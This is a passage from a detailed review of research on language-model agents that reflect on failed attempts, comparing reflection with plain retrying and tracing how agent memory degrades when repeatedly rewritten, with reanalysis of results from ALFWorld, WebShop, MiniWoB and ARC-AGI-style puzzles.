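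Shinn and colleagues also tried tests without written reflections on the 50 hardest Rust problems, where reflecting without tests had lowered GPT-4's accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 60%, the same as with a single attempt, while tests and reflections together raised it to 68%. This fits the idea that a written diagnosis helps only when it is based on evidence. But the agent also used the tests to decide when to stop editing, so their benefit may not have come from better diagnoses.

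### Wiping the memory

The frozen tasks may have been harder, so a high repetition rate doesn't show that the reflections caused the failures. Dixit and colleagues therefore ran their memory-wiping test on all 16 tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo, the model they identify in the logs. The agent quickly solved two tasks (the "memory-harmful" cases) but did not solve the other 14 (the "task-hard" cases) within ten trials.

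The table shows these results and those for two remedies and a newer model, which are described below. The agent must examine an object under a desk lamp in the three lamp tasks and put an object somewhere in each of the other 13.

| Task | Original log | No memory | Quoted failed step | Failures extracted by program | GPT-4o-mini, ordinary reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp task 31 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
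| Lamp task 97 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lamp task 35 | 13 | unsolved | unsolved | 4 | unsolved |
| 13 placing tasks | 2 to 14 | none solved | none solved | none solved | none solved |

Dixit and colleagues describe the numbers as trials to solve, which contradicts their report that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks. The numbers for the original runs add up to 121, the total number of reflections, and average 7.6, the reported number of trials to a solution. They therefore seem to count failed trials before a success. If the agent had never solved a task, it would have reached the 15-trial limit and written 14 or 15 reflections. Only the task with the mug and the tomato, with 14, could be such a case.

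A result from the original Reflexion paper supports this reading. Four of the 16 tasks have 12 or more failures in the log, so they would still have been unsolved after 12 trials. Shinn and colleagues reported that 130 of the 134 tasks were complete after 12 trials, which also leaves four. They name GPT-3 as their model, so the logs may come from a different experiment.

If the original runs did succeed, the result for the 14 "task-hard" tasks is almost the opposite of the published one. The original agent, with its frozen reflections, solved ten of the tasks within ten trials, and the agent without memory solved none. Memory may have helped on these tasks.

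But the runs differed in more than memory. The original logs are older and may come from a different version of GPT-3.5-turbo, since OpenAI has released several. In the reruns, the agents also failed all 520 attempts at the 13 placing tasks, across four conditions and two models. They solved only lamp tasks, which don't require putting anything down. The simulator may have rejected the wording of their placing commands. Dixit and colleagues print an example in which the command "put mug 1 in coffeemachine 1" gets the reply "Nothing happens".

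The finding that none of the 121 reflections had the correct object also needs checking. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the names of the game files. If those files were in a different order from the logs, they would have compared each reflection with another room's task. Heating a tomato in a microwave is an ordinary ALFWorld task, so the 14 reflections about it might accurately describe a different game. A mismatch would also explain how agents whose reflections apparently named the wrong object for many trials later succeeded. It would undermine the memory test too, since the reruns would have used different games from the original runs. The mismatch is only a possibility, but comparing each reflection with the task description in its own trajectory would confirm it or rule it out.

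The two lamp tasks remain as the direct evidence of harm. If the numbers in the table count failures, the agent without memory failed each task once and then solved it. In the original runs, the agent also failed the first trial, when its memory was empty, and then failed six or seven more times with reflections. An agent with a one-in-three chance of success per trial would fail six times in a row about 9% of the time and seven times about 6% of the time. The two tasks also came from a group in which long runs of failure were overrepresented, and each has only one reported rerun. The reruns did not include ordinary Reflexion with GPT-3.5-turbo, so it is unclear whether the tasks would still have been difficult with reflections.

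### Quoting or extracting the failed step

Dixit and colleagues tried two ways of basing reflections on the record of what happened. One was a new prompt that required the model to quote the failed action and the environment's response, give the cause in one sentence, and write a plan naming exact objects. With this prompt, the agent solved the same two tasks as the agent without memory.

The other method, programmatic feedback extraction, uses a program to search the trajectory for actions that returned "Nothing happens" and for actions that the agent repeated exactly. The program lists these in the reflection prompt, along with the task description and an instruction not to invent other interpretations. With this method, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks.

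The third task was lamp task 35, which the agent had failed both with no memory and with quoted steps. The extracted list included a failed attempt to use a lamp, after which the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded. The remedy plausibly helped here, but one extra task in a single run is weak evidence. The rise in correct object names is even weaker evidence, because the new prompt restates the task and asks for exact object names.

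For HumanEval, the program extracted the failed test and the type of error. All 18 new reflections mentioned the error type, but the agent still solved two of the four frozen problems, gaining one and losing one it had solved before. Dixit and colleagues attribute the loss to the structured prompt disrupting a strategy that had worked. Extraction can't explain the gain, because the agent solved that problem on its first attempt, before it had written any reflection.

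The reported average repetition rate on these problems also fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two of them on the first attempt, so they had no reflections and counted as zero. On the two problems with reflections, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 on one and from 0.50 to 1.00 on the other.

Without either remedy, GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections on the 16 ALFWorld tasks. It solved two tasks, the same number as GPT-3.5-turbo without memory. Its reflections still repeated themselves, at an average rate of 0.53. They were often numbered lists of general advice, and in one task the agent copied this planning text into its actions for nine trials in a row. Naming the right object was therefore not enough, although if the placing commands were faulty, the agent would have failed 13 of the tasks even with perfect reflections.

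### What kind of detail helps

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback detail more directly. After each failed answer, a model tried again with a particular kind of feedback, for up to five attempts. One set of specialist questions came with a rubric listing the requirements for a correct answer. The researchers measured how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later one. The results combine five models, each tested on 30 questions.

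| Feedback after a failed answer | Missed requirements repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| None (independent attempts) | 36.5 |
| Only that the answer failed | 34.4 |
| A critique by a model without the rubric | 36.8 |
| A critique by a model with the rubric | 73.8 |

A bare verdict didn't help here, as Dixit and colleagues would predict, but neither did a detailed critique from a model that didn't have the rubric. The critique helped only when it added information about the requirements, which a self-written reflection usually can't do.

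A bare verdict can still be enough when a model can work out its error. In the same study, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on two sets of programming problems by 17 to 26 percentage points over independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, it changed the rate by at most 3.3 points. How the models revise may partly explain the difference. In six runs on these problems, an average of 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the failed attempt, while Sonnet 4.6 never resubmitted the same program.

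GPT-4o-mini also improved when told only whether it had passed or failed in *GraphInstruct* (2026), where models had to generate graphs that met a list of constraints. This accounted for 75% of the improvement from feedback, and naming the broken constraints added the rest. More detail can lower scores. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking's success rate fell steadily under a chain-of-thought prompt as the feedback became more detailed, though it solved 68% of puzzles with detailed suggestions under another style of prompt.

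*MoMHa* (2026) compares detailed records with written summaries as feedback for a model that repeatedly revises the software around other language models. On a text-classification task, the best version it produced reached 41.0% accuracy when the feedback on earlier versions contained only scores, 34.9% when it also contained written summaries, and 57.0% with the full records. The suggested reason is that a summary can hide which of several model calls failed. This supports the idea that locating the failed step matters, but it also shows a risk of replacing a record with a summary.

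### How often models diagnose a failure correctly

Even with the full record, language models often fail to find the mistake. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading reasoning models identified the step that caused the failure less than 15% of the time. *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces how steps depend on one another, scored 29.1% on the harder logs in a benchmark for this problem, while a rival method scored 17.0%.

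*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) splits diagnosis into three questions: whether the agent made a mistake, where it was, and what caused it. It uses 1,821 episodes from six kinds of task, including ALFWorld. Two AI annotators labelled the episodes, and people settled their disagreements. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B recognised that something had gone wrong in about 94% and 95% of episodes, but each answered all three questions correctly less than 30% of the time.

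The researchers then gave agents a failed episode to learn from and placed them just before a similar mistake could occur. For mistakes confined to a single action, agents avoided the mistake 48.5% of the time when the model's diagnosis had been fully correct and 37.3% of the time otherwise. When the model had located the mistake, whether or not it understood the cause, agents avoided the mistake slightly less often than when it had not (34.6% against 39.6%). These are correlations, and some mistakes may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid.

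Wrong diagnoses did not greatly lower the average ALFWorld score. With Qwen3-32B, Reflexion scored 50.6, compared with 50.7 for an agent without memory. With GPT-4.1, Reflexion scored 52.7 and the agent without memory scored 49.3. The reflections in the frozen tasks, if they were false, may therefore be unusual for ALFWorld.

### Repeating an error after explaining it

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested whether models avoid an error after reflecting on it. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. One question asks for the price of a ball that is $1.00 cheaper than a bat, when the two together cost $1.10. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

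The models had to either invent four questions or find four existing trick questions, without copying any from the published tests. Three language models judged the results. For each question that failed, the model explained the failure and wrote itself advice as keywords, as an explanation and as step-by-step instructions. It then tried four more times, once with each form of advice and once with none. The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

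The first round left 197 failed questions, and four new attempts at each made 788. Of these, 567 failed, and 484 of the failures repeated the original kind of error. That is 85% of the failed attempts and about 61% of all new attempts.

A few kinds of error were common, so some repetition would have occurred by chance. If the second failures had been random draws from the same mix of errors, 74.7% would have matched the original. The observed rate was about 11 percentage points higher. In one example, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly stated that it was not in the published tests, and chose it again after reflecting.

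However, the reflections can't be blamed for the repetition, because it was slightly more common without them. With a plain retry, 88.8% of the failed attempts repeated the original kind of error, compared with 84% to 85% for the three forms of advice. A plain retry also recovered about as many questions as keywords or instructions did, and only the written explanation did better, so much of the improvement came from retrying.

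## Reflection compared with simply trying again

An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts, because 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88. Its cumulative success rate rises from 30% to 51%, 66%, 76%, 83% and 88%, even though it learns nothing between attempts. The curve climbs steeply and then levels off, like that of an agent that improves with practice.

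The curve would rise even if the agent's notes did harm. Suppose notes on past failures lower the chance of success to 20% on every attempt after the first. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

1 − 0.7 × 0.8ᵏ⁻¹

which gives 44% after two attempts and 77% after six, compared with 51% and 88% without notes. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) uses a model of this form for agents that keep a failed attempt in their prompt. According to *Feedback That Backfires*, fitting that model to software-repair results showed that the formula for independent attempts overstated success within three attempts by 17.4 points.

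Researchers have to measure the retry baseline because the formula gives only its upper limit. According to *Hippo* (2026), an agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. If its chance of success had been 64.3% on every task, it would have solved more than 99.9% of them. The agent must have almost always succeeded or almost always failed on most tasks.

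Retries also help only if they differ, which requires some randomness in the model's output or a change in the prompt. In tests of very small models in *Feedback That Backfires*, deleting a failed call and retrying from the clean prompt made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent. One baseline in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) makes repeats less likely by raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, between attempts.

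Results from retrying without reflection can differ widely. In 2023, Shinn and colleagues reported that their agents without reflections never solved any of the HotPotQA questions they had failed on the first trial. When Bai and colleagues ran this test with GPT-4o-mini, an agent without reflections improved from 36 correct answers out of 100 to 50 in five trials.

### Six trials with and without notes

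Bai and colleagues built VRL-Bench to compare methods over six trials. All methods share the first trial, and the baseline is retrying without memory. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and GLM-4.7-FlashX, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The tests used 100 WebShop requests and 64 kinds of task, with ten cases each, from MiniWoB, a collection of short browser tasks such as logging in or booking a flight. A WebShop request stays the same across trials, but each MiniWoB trial is a new instance of the same kind of task, so details from the previous trial may be out of date.

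Besides Reflexion, VRL-Bench adapts two methods designed to carry lessons from one task to another. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a single sheet of advice and replaces it at each update, while ACE only adds entries to its list. In VRL-Bench, however, both learn only from failures in the current case, and the program clears their memory before the next case.

The table shows the percentage of cases each method solved within six trials. The difference from retry follows in percentage points, with its 95% interval in brackets.

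| Setting | Retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9, +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) | 85.8, −1.6 (−5.5 to +1.7) | 89.4, +2.0 (+0.2 to +4.4) |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9, +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) | 81.6, −0.9 (−3.1 to +1.7) | 84.5, +2.0 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2, −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) | 79.2, −3.3 (−6.3 to −0.3) | 82.7, +0.2 (−1.7 to +2.2) |
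| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 51, +6 (0 to +12) | 46, +1 (−6 to +8) | 59, +14 (+7 to +22) |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39 | 55, +16 (+8 to +25) | 45, +6 (−2 to +14) | 50, +11 (+2 to +20) |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50 | 46, −4 (−12 to +4) | 39, −11 (−19 to −3) | 45, −5 (−13 to +3) |

Each method scored below retry in at least one of the six settings. Reflexion gained 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop but fell below retry in both environments with GLM-4.7-FlashX. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored below retry in four settings and ACE in one.

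Only two of these seven losses have intervals that exclude zero, and both are Dynamic Cheatsheet's with GLM-4.7-FlashX. Bai and colleagues did not adjust for making 18 comparisons. After a standard correction, no losses remain significant, and only two gains do, both on WebShop (Reflexion with GPT-5.4 nano and ACE with DeepSeek-V4-Flash). However, Dynamic Cheatsheet's two losses came from the same model on unrelated tasks. Combining their p-values, 0.0043 and 0.0127, gives about 0.0006, which is still small after allowing for the nine pairs of method and model. Chance probably doesn't explain those two losses, but it could explain Reflexion's.

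On WebShop, Reflexion recovered more failed requests than plain retry with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but fewer with GLM-4.7-FlashX, mainly because plain retry worked better with GLM-4.7-FlashX. After a failed first trial, Reflexion recovered about a fifth of requests with each model (12 of 61 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 of 67 with GLM-4.7-FlashX). Plain retry recovered 6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 17 with GLM-4.7-FlashX. Whether reflection helps a model therefore depends partly on how often that model would succeed by simply trying again.

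An earlier comparison, *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), gave GPT-3.5 up to 30 attempts at each of 50 WebShop requests. Reflexion solved 35% and repeated attempts without reflection solved 32%, a difference of one or two requests. On HotPotQA, with up to 50 attempts, Reflexion solved 51% and repeated attempts without reflection solved 38%.

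Even with equal numbers of attempts, reflection can use many more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than retrying. With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, Reflexion used about 78,500 tokens per request, compared with about 21,700 for retry. An agent without notes could have made more attempts with the same number of tokens.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared reflection with sampling several independent answers and taking the most common one, with both approaches generating the same number of tokens. The tests used maths questions and models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At 7 billion, a version of Reflexion that always reflected three times, and a similar method in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer, scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than voting. But the models were never told whether an answer was right, and an agent that has bought a product or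 moved a mug can't take a vote afterwards, so the result may not carry over to agents that are told after each trial whether they succeeded.

### Showing reflections only some of the time

A separate experiment by Bai and colleagues varied how often the agent saw its reflections. GPT-4o-mini attempted 134 ALFWorld tasks, with up to six trials each, and 100 HotPotQA questions, with up to five. The experiment compared five conditions that shared the same first trial. Two were ordinary Reflexion, which always shows the agent its stored reflections, and retrying without memory. In the other three, the agent wrote a reflection after every failure that left a usable record, but a program showed it the stored reflections before a given trial only with probability 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on the condition.

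The table gives the cumulative percentage solved in those last two conditions.

| Condition | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, always shown | 56.7 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| ALFWorld, memory-free | 56.7 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| HotPotQA, always shown | 36 | 43 | 46 | 48 | 49 | – |
| HotPotQA, memory-free | 36 | 42 | 44 | 47 | 50 | – |

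On HotPotQA, until the last trial, agents that reflected answered one or two more questions correctly than agents that simply tried again. In the last trial they answered one fewer, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −5 to +3 points, so it is no evidence that reflection does harm.

On ALFWorld, the agent with reflections always in its prompt solved no new tasks after the third trial. It had 32 tasks left and failed all 96 attempts at them over the next three trials. The memory-free agent succeeded in 10 of 121 attempts over those same three trials. It also solved 13 of the 32 tasks the reflecting agent had left, so they were not all beyond the model.

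Showing the reflections 75% of the time gave the highest final score on ALFWorld, 81.3%. This was 6.7 points above memory-free retry at the last trial (interval −2.2 to +15.7) and 7.1 points above it averaged over all six trials (interval 0.9 to 13.3). On HotPotQA, the same schedule scored 45%, the lowest of the five, so 75% is not a generally good setting.

Reflection and retry also recovered different tasks. On ALFWorld, 15 first-trial failures were solved only with reflections always shown and 13 only by memory-free retry. On HotPotQA, the counts were 2 and 3. The five conditions together recovered 49 of the 58 ALFWorld failures, compared with 33 for the best single condition, but pooling them allows up to 25 retries per task instead of five. Even two runs of the same method would recover somewhat different tasks by luck.

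There may still be a real difference between the methods. The published counts imply that pairs of the five conditions recovered an average of about 18 of the same ALFWorld tasks, but Reflexion and memory-free retry shared only 11. A second memory-free run would give a better measure of how much of this gap is luck.

In the three mixed conditions on ALFWorld, Bai and colleagues estimate that the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed attempt less often when it saw its reflections (10.9% of the time) than when it did not (37.6%). None of the exact repeats succeeded, but most of the changed attempts failed too, so an agent can vary its actions and still be following the same mistaken plan.

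### One account of the failure and one route

Bai and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between exploitation (using what past attempts suggest) and exploration (trying something else). A reflection gives one account of a failure. If the agent reads that account before every remaining trial, it may take the same route each time, while an attempt made without the reflection might happen to take another.

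A simple example reproduces the pattern. Suppose 100 shopping requests fail on the first trial. In half of them, the agent chose the right product but missed an option, and a reflection fixes this on the next trial. In the other half, it chose the wrong product, and its reflections keep leading it back to that product. The reflecting agent recovers 50 requests on its first retry and none afterwards. An agent without notes that has a 20% chance of success on every retry recovers, on average, a running total of 20, 36, 49, 59 and 67 requests over five retries, overtaking the reflecting agent on the fourth. This happens whether the reflections in the second half are false or just incomplete.

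Experiments in mathematics and programming give more direct evidence for lost variety. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares independent answers with answers that a model wrote one after another while seeing its earlier ones. The independent answers gave better results than the same number of sequential ones. Prompt length was not the main reason, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on programming problems at about 62% to 63%. Using the same method to choose among the answers in each set did not close the gap.

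But the sequential answers were more alike, and some were identical. The models also reasoned for less time when the prompt included an earlier answer. Gu and colleagues conclude that reduced exploration is a main cause of the gap. On the maths questions, a bare request to answer again worked better than an instruction to find and correct problems in the last answer. An earlier attempt in the prompt can therefore reduce exploration even if the model writes no diagnosis of it.

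In one WebShop case, GPT-5.4 nano had to buy a foundation for sensitive skin in the shade MN4. On the shared first trial, it bought a product in that shade and received a reward of 2/3. This score could mean that the shade and price were right but the product lacked a requested attribute. With Reflexion, the agent opened another product on the second trial but did not select MN4. On each of the next four trials, it returned to the first product and chose MN4 again. It never solved the task, for which the solution was a different product in the same shade.

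In another case, the agent bought the same sea salt six times. Bai and colleagues selected both cases by rules that required their own method to succeed where Reflexion failed, so the cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. In a case they chose without regard to the outcome, Reflexion succeeded on the third trial, while plain retry failed all six.

### Planning the remaining trials with VEX²

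The VEX² method prompts a language model to divide the remaining trials among several plans. After each failure, the model receives the task, the public rules, the record of failed attempts and the number of trials left. It lists alternative plans, assigns each a number of trials (zero for plans it sets aside) and writes guidance for the next trial. The agent reads the whole response, but no program enforces the allocation, and the model makes a new one after the next failure.

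With five trials left in the foundation case, VEX² assigned three to trying a different product for sensitive skin, two to rechecking the first product's options and none to repeating the purchase. The agent then selected MN4 on another product and succeeded on the second trial.

VEX² scored higher than retry in all six settings. The table gives its success rate and its lead over the other two methods in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

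| Setting | VEX² (%) | Lead over retry | Lead over Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.9 | +6.6 (+2.2 to +12.0) | +5.0 (+1.9 to +8.8) |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 87.0 | +4.5 (+0.5 to +9.4) | +1.1 (−0.9 to +3.8) |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 84.1 | +1.6 (−1.1 to +4.4) | +2.8 (+0.8 to +5.2) |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61 | +16 (+9 to +23) | +10 (+5 to +16) |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 56 | +17 (+10 to +25) | +1 (−8 to +10) |
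| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 58 | +8 (−1 to +17) | +12 (+2 to +22) |

With GLM-4.7-FlashX, the model on which Reflexion did worse than retry, the intervals for VEX²'s lead over retry include zero. On WebShop with that model, VEX² solved 15 requests that retry missed but missed 7 that retry solved. With GPT-5.4 nano, VEX² was barely better than Reflexion. The intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between repeated runs, so a second run could change the smaller gains.

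It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from dividing up the trials, because Bai and colleagues tested this together with the other parts of the VEX² prompt. The prompt also includes three worked examples and instructions to treat untested explanations as hypotheses and preserve choices that worked. On MiniWoB, VEX² also used two and a half to four times as many tokens as retry.

### False diagnosis or narrowed search

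A reflection could hold an agent back because it gives the wrong cause, like the false diagnoses in the household tasks, or because it gives a correct but partial cause that draws the agent's attention away from better routes. The VRL-Bench experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, because they vary whether the agent sees a reflection, not whether the reflection is true. The foundation case fits both, because a false belief that the first product was suitable would have sent the agent back to it, and so would a correct reminder to select MN4 if the agent knew of no other product in that shade.

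*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about diagnosis, using 40 simulated robot tasks in which an obvious approach fails for a hidden reason. In one task, a card on a shelf has a weight in one end and falls if the robot slides that end out first. On tasks that reset between attempts, memory clearly helped. GPT-6 Astra succeeded within three attempts in 86% of cases when it kept its full history and in 62% when it retried without memory. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 79% and 58%. These tasks favour memory by design, since repeating the first approach cannot solve them. The agents with memory also kept the whole record of their attempts, not just their own explanations.

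Even so, the agents often repeated the decisive mistake. After failing with the weighted end of the card, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid the same end out again in 10 of 11 retries. When the two models missed the cause of a failure, they blamed a slip in the movement about half the time, and this false diagnosis narrowed their search to adjusting speed, force or distance.

Xie and colleagues then gave new agents different amounts of information about failed first attempts on eight tasks. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 43% of retries when told only that the attempt had failed, and in 93% when also told the hidden cause and the size of the error. GPT-6 Astra rose from 29% to 71%. A correct account of the cause also directs an agent towards particular actions, but here it helped far more than it hurt. When the agents were also given the exact repair, GPT-6 Astra rose to 86%, but Opus 5.5 fell to 83%. That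 fall is three retries out of 30, too few to show that correct instructions made the agent inflexible.

A partly correct diagnosis may neither help nor hurt much. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retried 181 software repairs that GPT-5.4 mini had failed. A plain retry fixed 29.8% of them, a retry with a self-written lesson fixed 37.2%, and a retry with the transcript of the failure fixed 39.2%, but neither gain over the plain retry was statistically significant. The lessons named a file that needed changing in 92.8% of cases. Retries succeeded 37.6% of the time when the lesson listed such a file first and 34.8% when it did not. However, only 23 lessons fell in the second group, and naming the right file is only part of a diagnosis.

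The clearest change with memory was that fewer agents gave up without editing any code. Agents gave up this way in 30.9% of plain retries and 13.8% of retries with the transcript. Memory can therefore affect how hard an agent tries, apart from any effect on where it looks.

Reflections can also omit alternative plans without measurably lowering success. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) examined 24 accounts that an agent wrote after failing a visual puzzle about removing bolts. In all 24, the agent blamed its execution or a missed observation. In 15, it told itself to continue or retest the failed plan, and it never proposed a different one. The accounts had no measurable effect on completion rates compared with a cleared history.

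Telling an agent to change its approach after a failure might help even when it can't identify the cause. Xie and colleagues prompted GPT-6.1 Sol to write a short factual note after a failure and change at least one decisive physical choice, not just speed or force. Success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, while first-attempt success rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%. They also told the agent to test its assumptions with small movements and recheck completed steps, so the required change may not account for the whole gain.

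## Memory that is rewritten after every task

In the retry experiments, each agent's notes covered a single task, and the program deleted them before the next one. An agent meant to improve across tasks keeps its notes, and a model consolidates them after each task or batch of tasks. If the agent then gets worse, the cause could be the experience (failed attempts, false diagnoses) or the rewriting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues separated these two causes in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) by keeping the trajectories fixed and changing only how a model consolidated them. In their cleanest tests, every trajectory was a success or came with a correct solution.

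### Three ways to consolidate the same experience

In the one-pass regime, the model reads the whole pool of trajectories at once and writes the lessons. In the grouped regime, it does this separately for each task type, and a program joins the results. In the streamed regime, it receives the pool in batches and updates the lessons after each batch, so earlier lessons become part of the input for later ones. The acting agent then gets all the lessons in its prompt. On ALFWorld, streaming scored 17 to 38 points lower than a single pass over the same trajectories, and grouping by task type worked better than mixing the types.

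Zhang and colleagues also built ARC-AGI Stream to trace where lessons go wrong. Its puzzles are modelled on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The solver sees ten pairs of grids and writes a Python function that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects (the largest ones, say, or those inside a frame) with one of seven changes, such as recolouring or mirroring them. The researchers therefore know which puzzles belong together, and they have a correct program for each.

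The solver gives one answer to each of these puzzles and gets no observations or rewards along the way. The tests therefore isolate the rewriting step, but the size of an effect may not carry over to sequential tasks, such as those an agent does in a simulated house.

The agent stores solved puzzles and lessons separately. At each step it can retain a solved puzzle, delete an entry or consolidate several puzzles into a lesson. In the forced version it must consolidate every time and keeps no solved puzzles between rounds. In the automatic version it chooses, and in a third version it can only retain and delete.

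### A rise and then a fall

On ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini updated its lessons after every four trajectories. Its score peaked near the 20th step and had declined by the 100th at every memory size tested, sometimes below the no-memory baseline. In a longer run, the model went through 485 trajectories 20 times. Its average test score was 7.45 after the first pass, −7.68 after the tenth and −8.66 after the twentieth.

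Zhang and colleagues tested an agent on WebShop with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), a method that turns trajectories into reusable templates of actions called workflows. The agent succeeded on 64% of 50 shopping requests with workflows from 8 trajectories, but on only 20% with workflows from 128, the same as with no memory. The fall is about 4.5 standard errors, too large to be chance. The number of updates grew with the number of trajectories, but performance held up when the agent read the trajectories instead of the workflows, so more experience was not itself the problem.

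Memory that starts out good can still get worse as it is rewritten. GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful ALFWorld attempts in a single pass, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote them 200 times, using six more trajectories each time. Three Qwen3.5 models played 48 games with the lessons from different stages. The 4B and 9B models each won 35 games with the lessons after 20 rewrites, but only 15 and 16 after 200, compared with 15 without memory. The 27B model won 41 games with the original lessons and 22 after 200 rewrites, compared with 19 without memory. Much of the decline may be due to GPT-5-nano being a weak writer, though all the trajectories it used were successful.

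By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons began with advice to light up objects with the desk lamp, which applies to only 8 of the 48 games. Two lessons were identical. A useful early lesson, that an agent can cool or clean an object without first putting it inside the appliance, had disappeared.

The loss can also be sudden. In another ALFWorld run, one update merged 50 lessons into one. The three Qwen models then had 6, 10 and 13 fewer wins, though they still did better than without memory. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which introduced the ACE method, reports a similar case on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to do everyday tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. One full rewrite shortened the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

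### Puzzles the model had already solved

Zhang and colleagues took 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, fed the puzzles and their correct solutions through the consolidation process, and tested the model on them again. It failed on about half. The paper gives several figures for this drop, and the starting score of 100% exaggerates it. Puzzles chosen because the model solved them will include some it solved by luck, so its score would fall on a second test even without lessons.

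In ten repeated runs, which give a better estimate, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% on the 19 puzzles with lessons from batched consolidation and 55.8% with lessons from streamed consolidation. The researchers also tested a larger set of 33 puzzles, which GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of its runs without memory.

| GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles, ten runs | Average accuracy (%) | Solved in at least one run |
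|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5 | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1 | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5 | 20 of 33 |

The no-memory score has the same bias, because the researchers used those runs to choose the puzzles. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, about seven standard errors, doesn't have this bias because the researchers measured both scores after choosing the puzzles.

After one round, the average solve rate had barely changed, but 11 puzzles had become unsolvable in all ten runs. The other 22 must therefore have averaged about 83%, well above the 58.5% for the whole set without memory. The first lessons made some puzzles easier and others unsolvable, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average. After ten rounds, the puzzles that GPT-5.4 could still solve averaged about 64%, so most of the later decline came from losing the early gains on solvable puzzles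 rather than from more puzzles becoming unsolvable.

### Frontier models managing their own memory

In these tests, a fixed procedure decided when to consolidate memory. Zhang and colleagues also gave four stronger models control of their own memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. Each model had the largest reasoning budget available and could inspect, revise or delete anything it had stored. The scores are the percentage of 50 puzzles solved.

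| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

All four models rose above their no-memory scores and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its no-memory score, GLM 5.2 returned exactly to its own, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 10 points below theirs. Claude Sonnet 5's result contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that every model fell to or below its no-memory level.

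Comparing a model's best score with its final one will usually show some decline, because scores on 50 puzzles vary by several points from test to test and the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. The 22-point falls for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are hard to explain this way, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by only six and five puzzles, and GPT-5.5 had risen by only one. Together, the four models solved 84 of 200 puzzles without memory, 111 at their best and 78 at the end. This is good evidence that they lost their gains, but not that they ended up worse than they were without memory.

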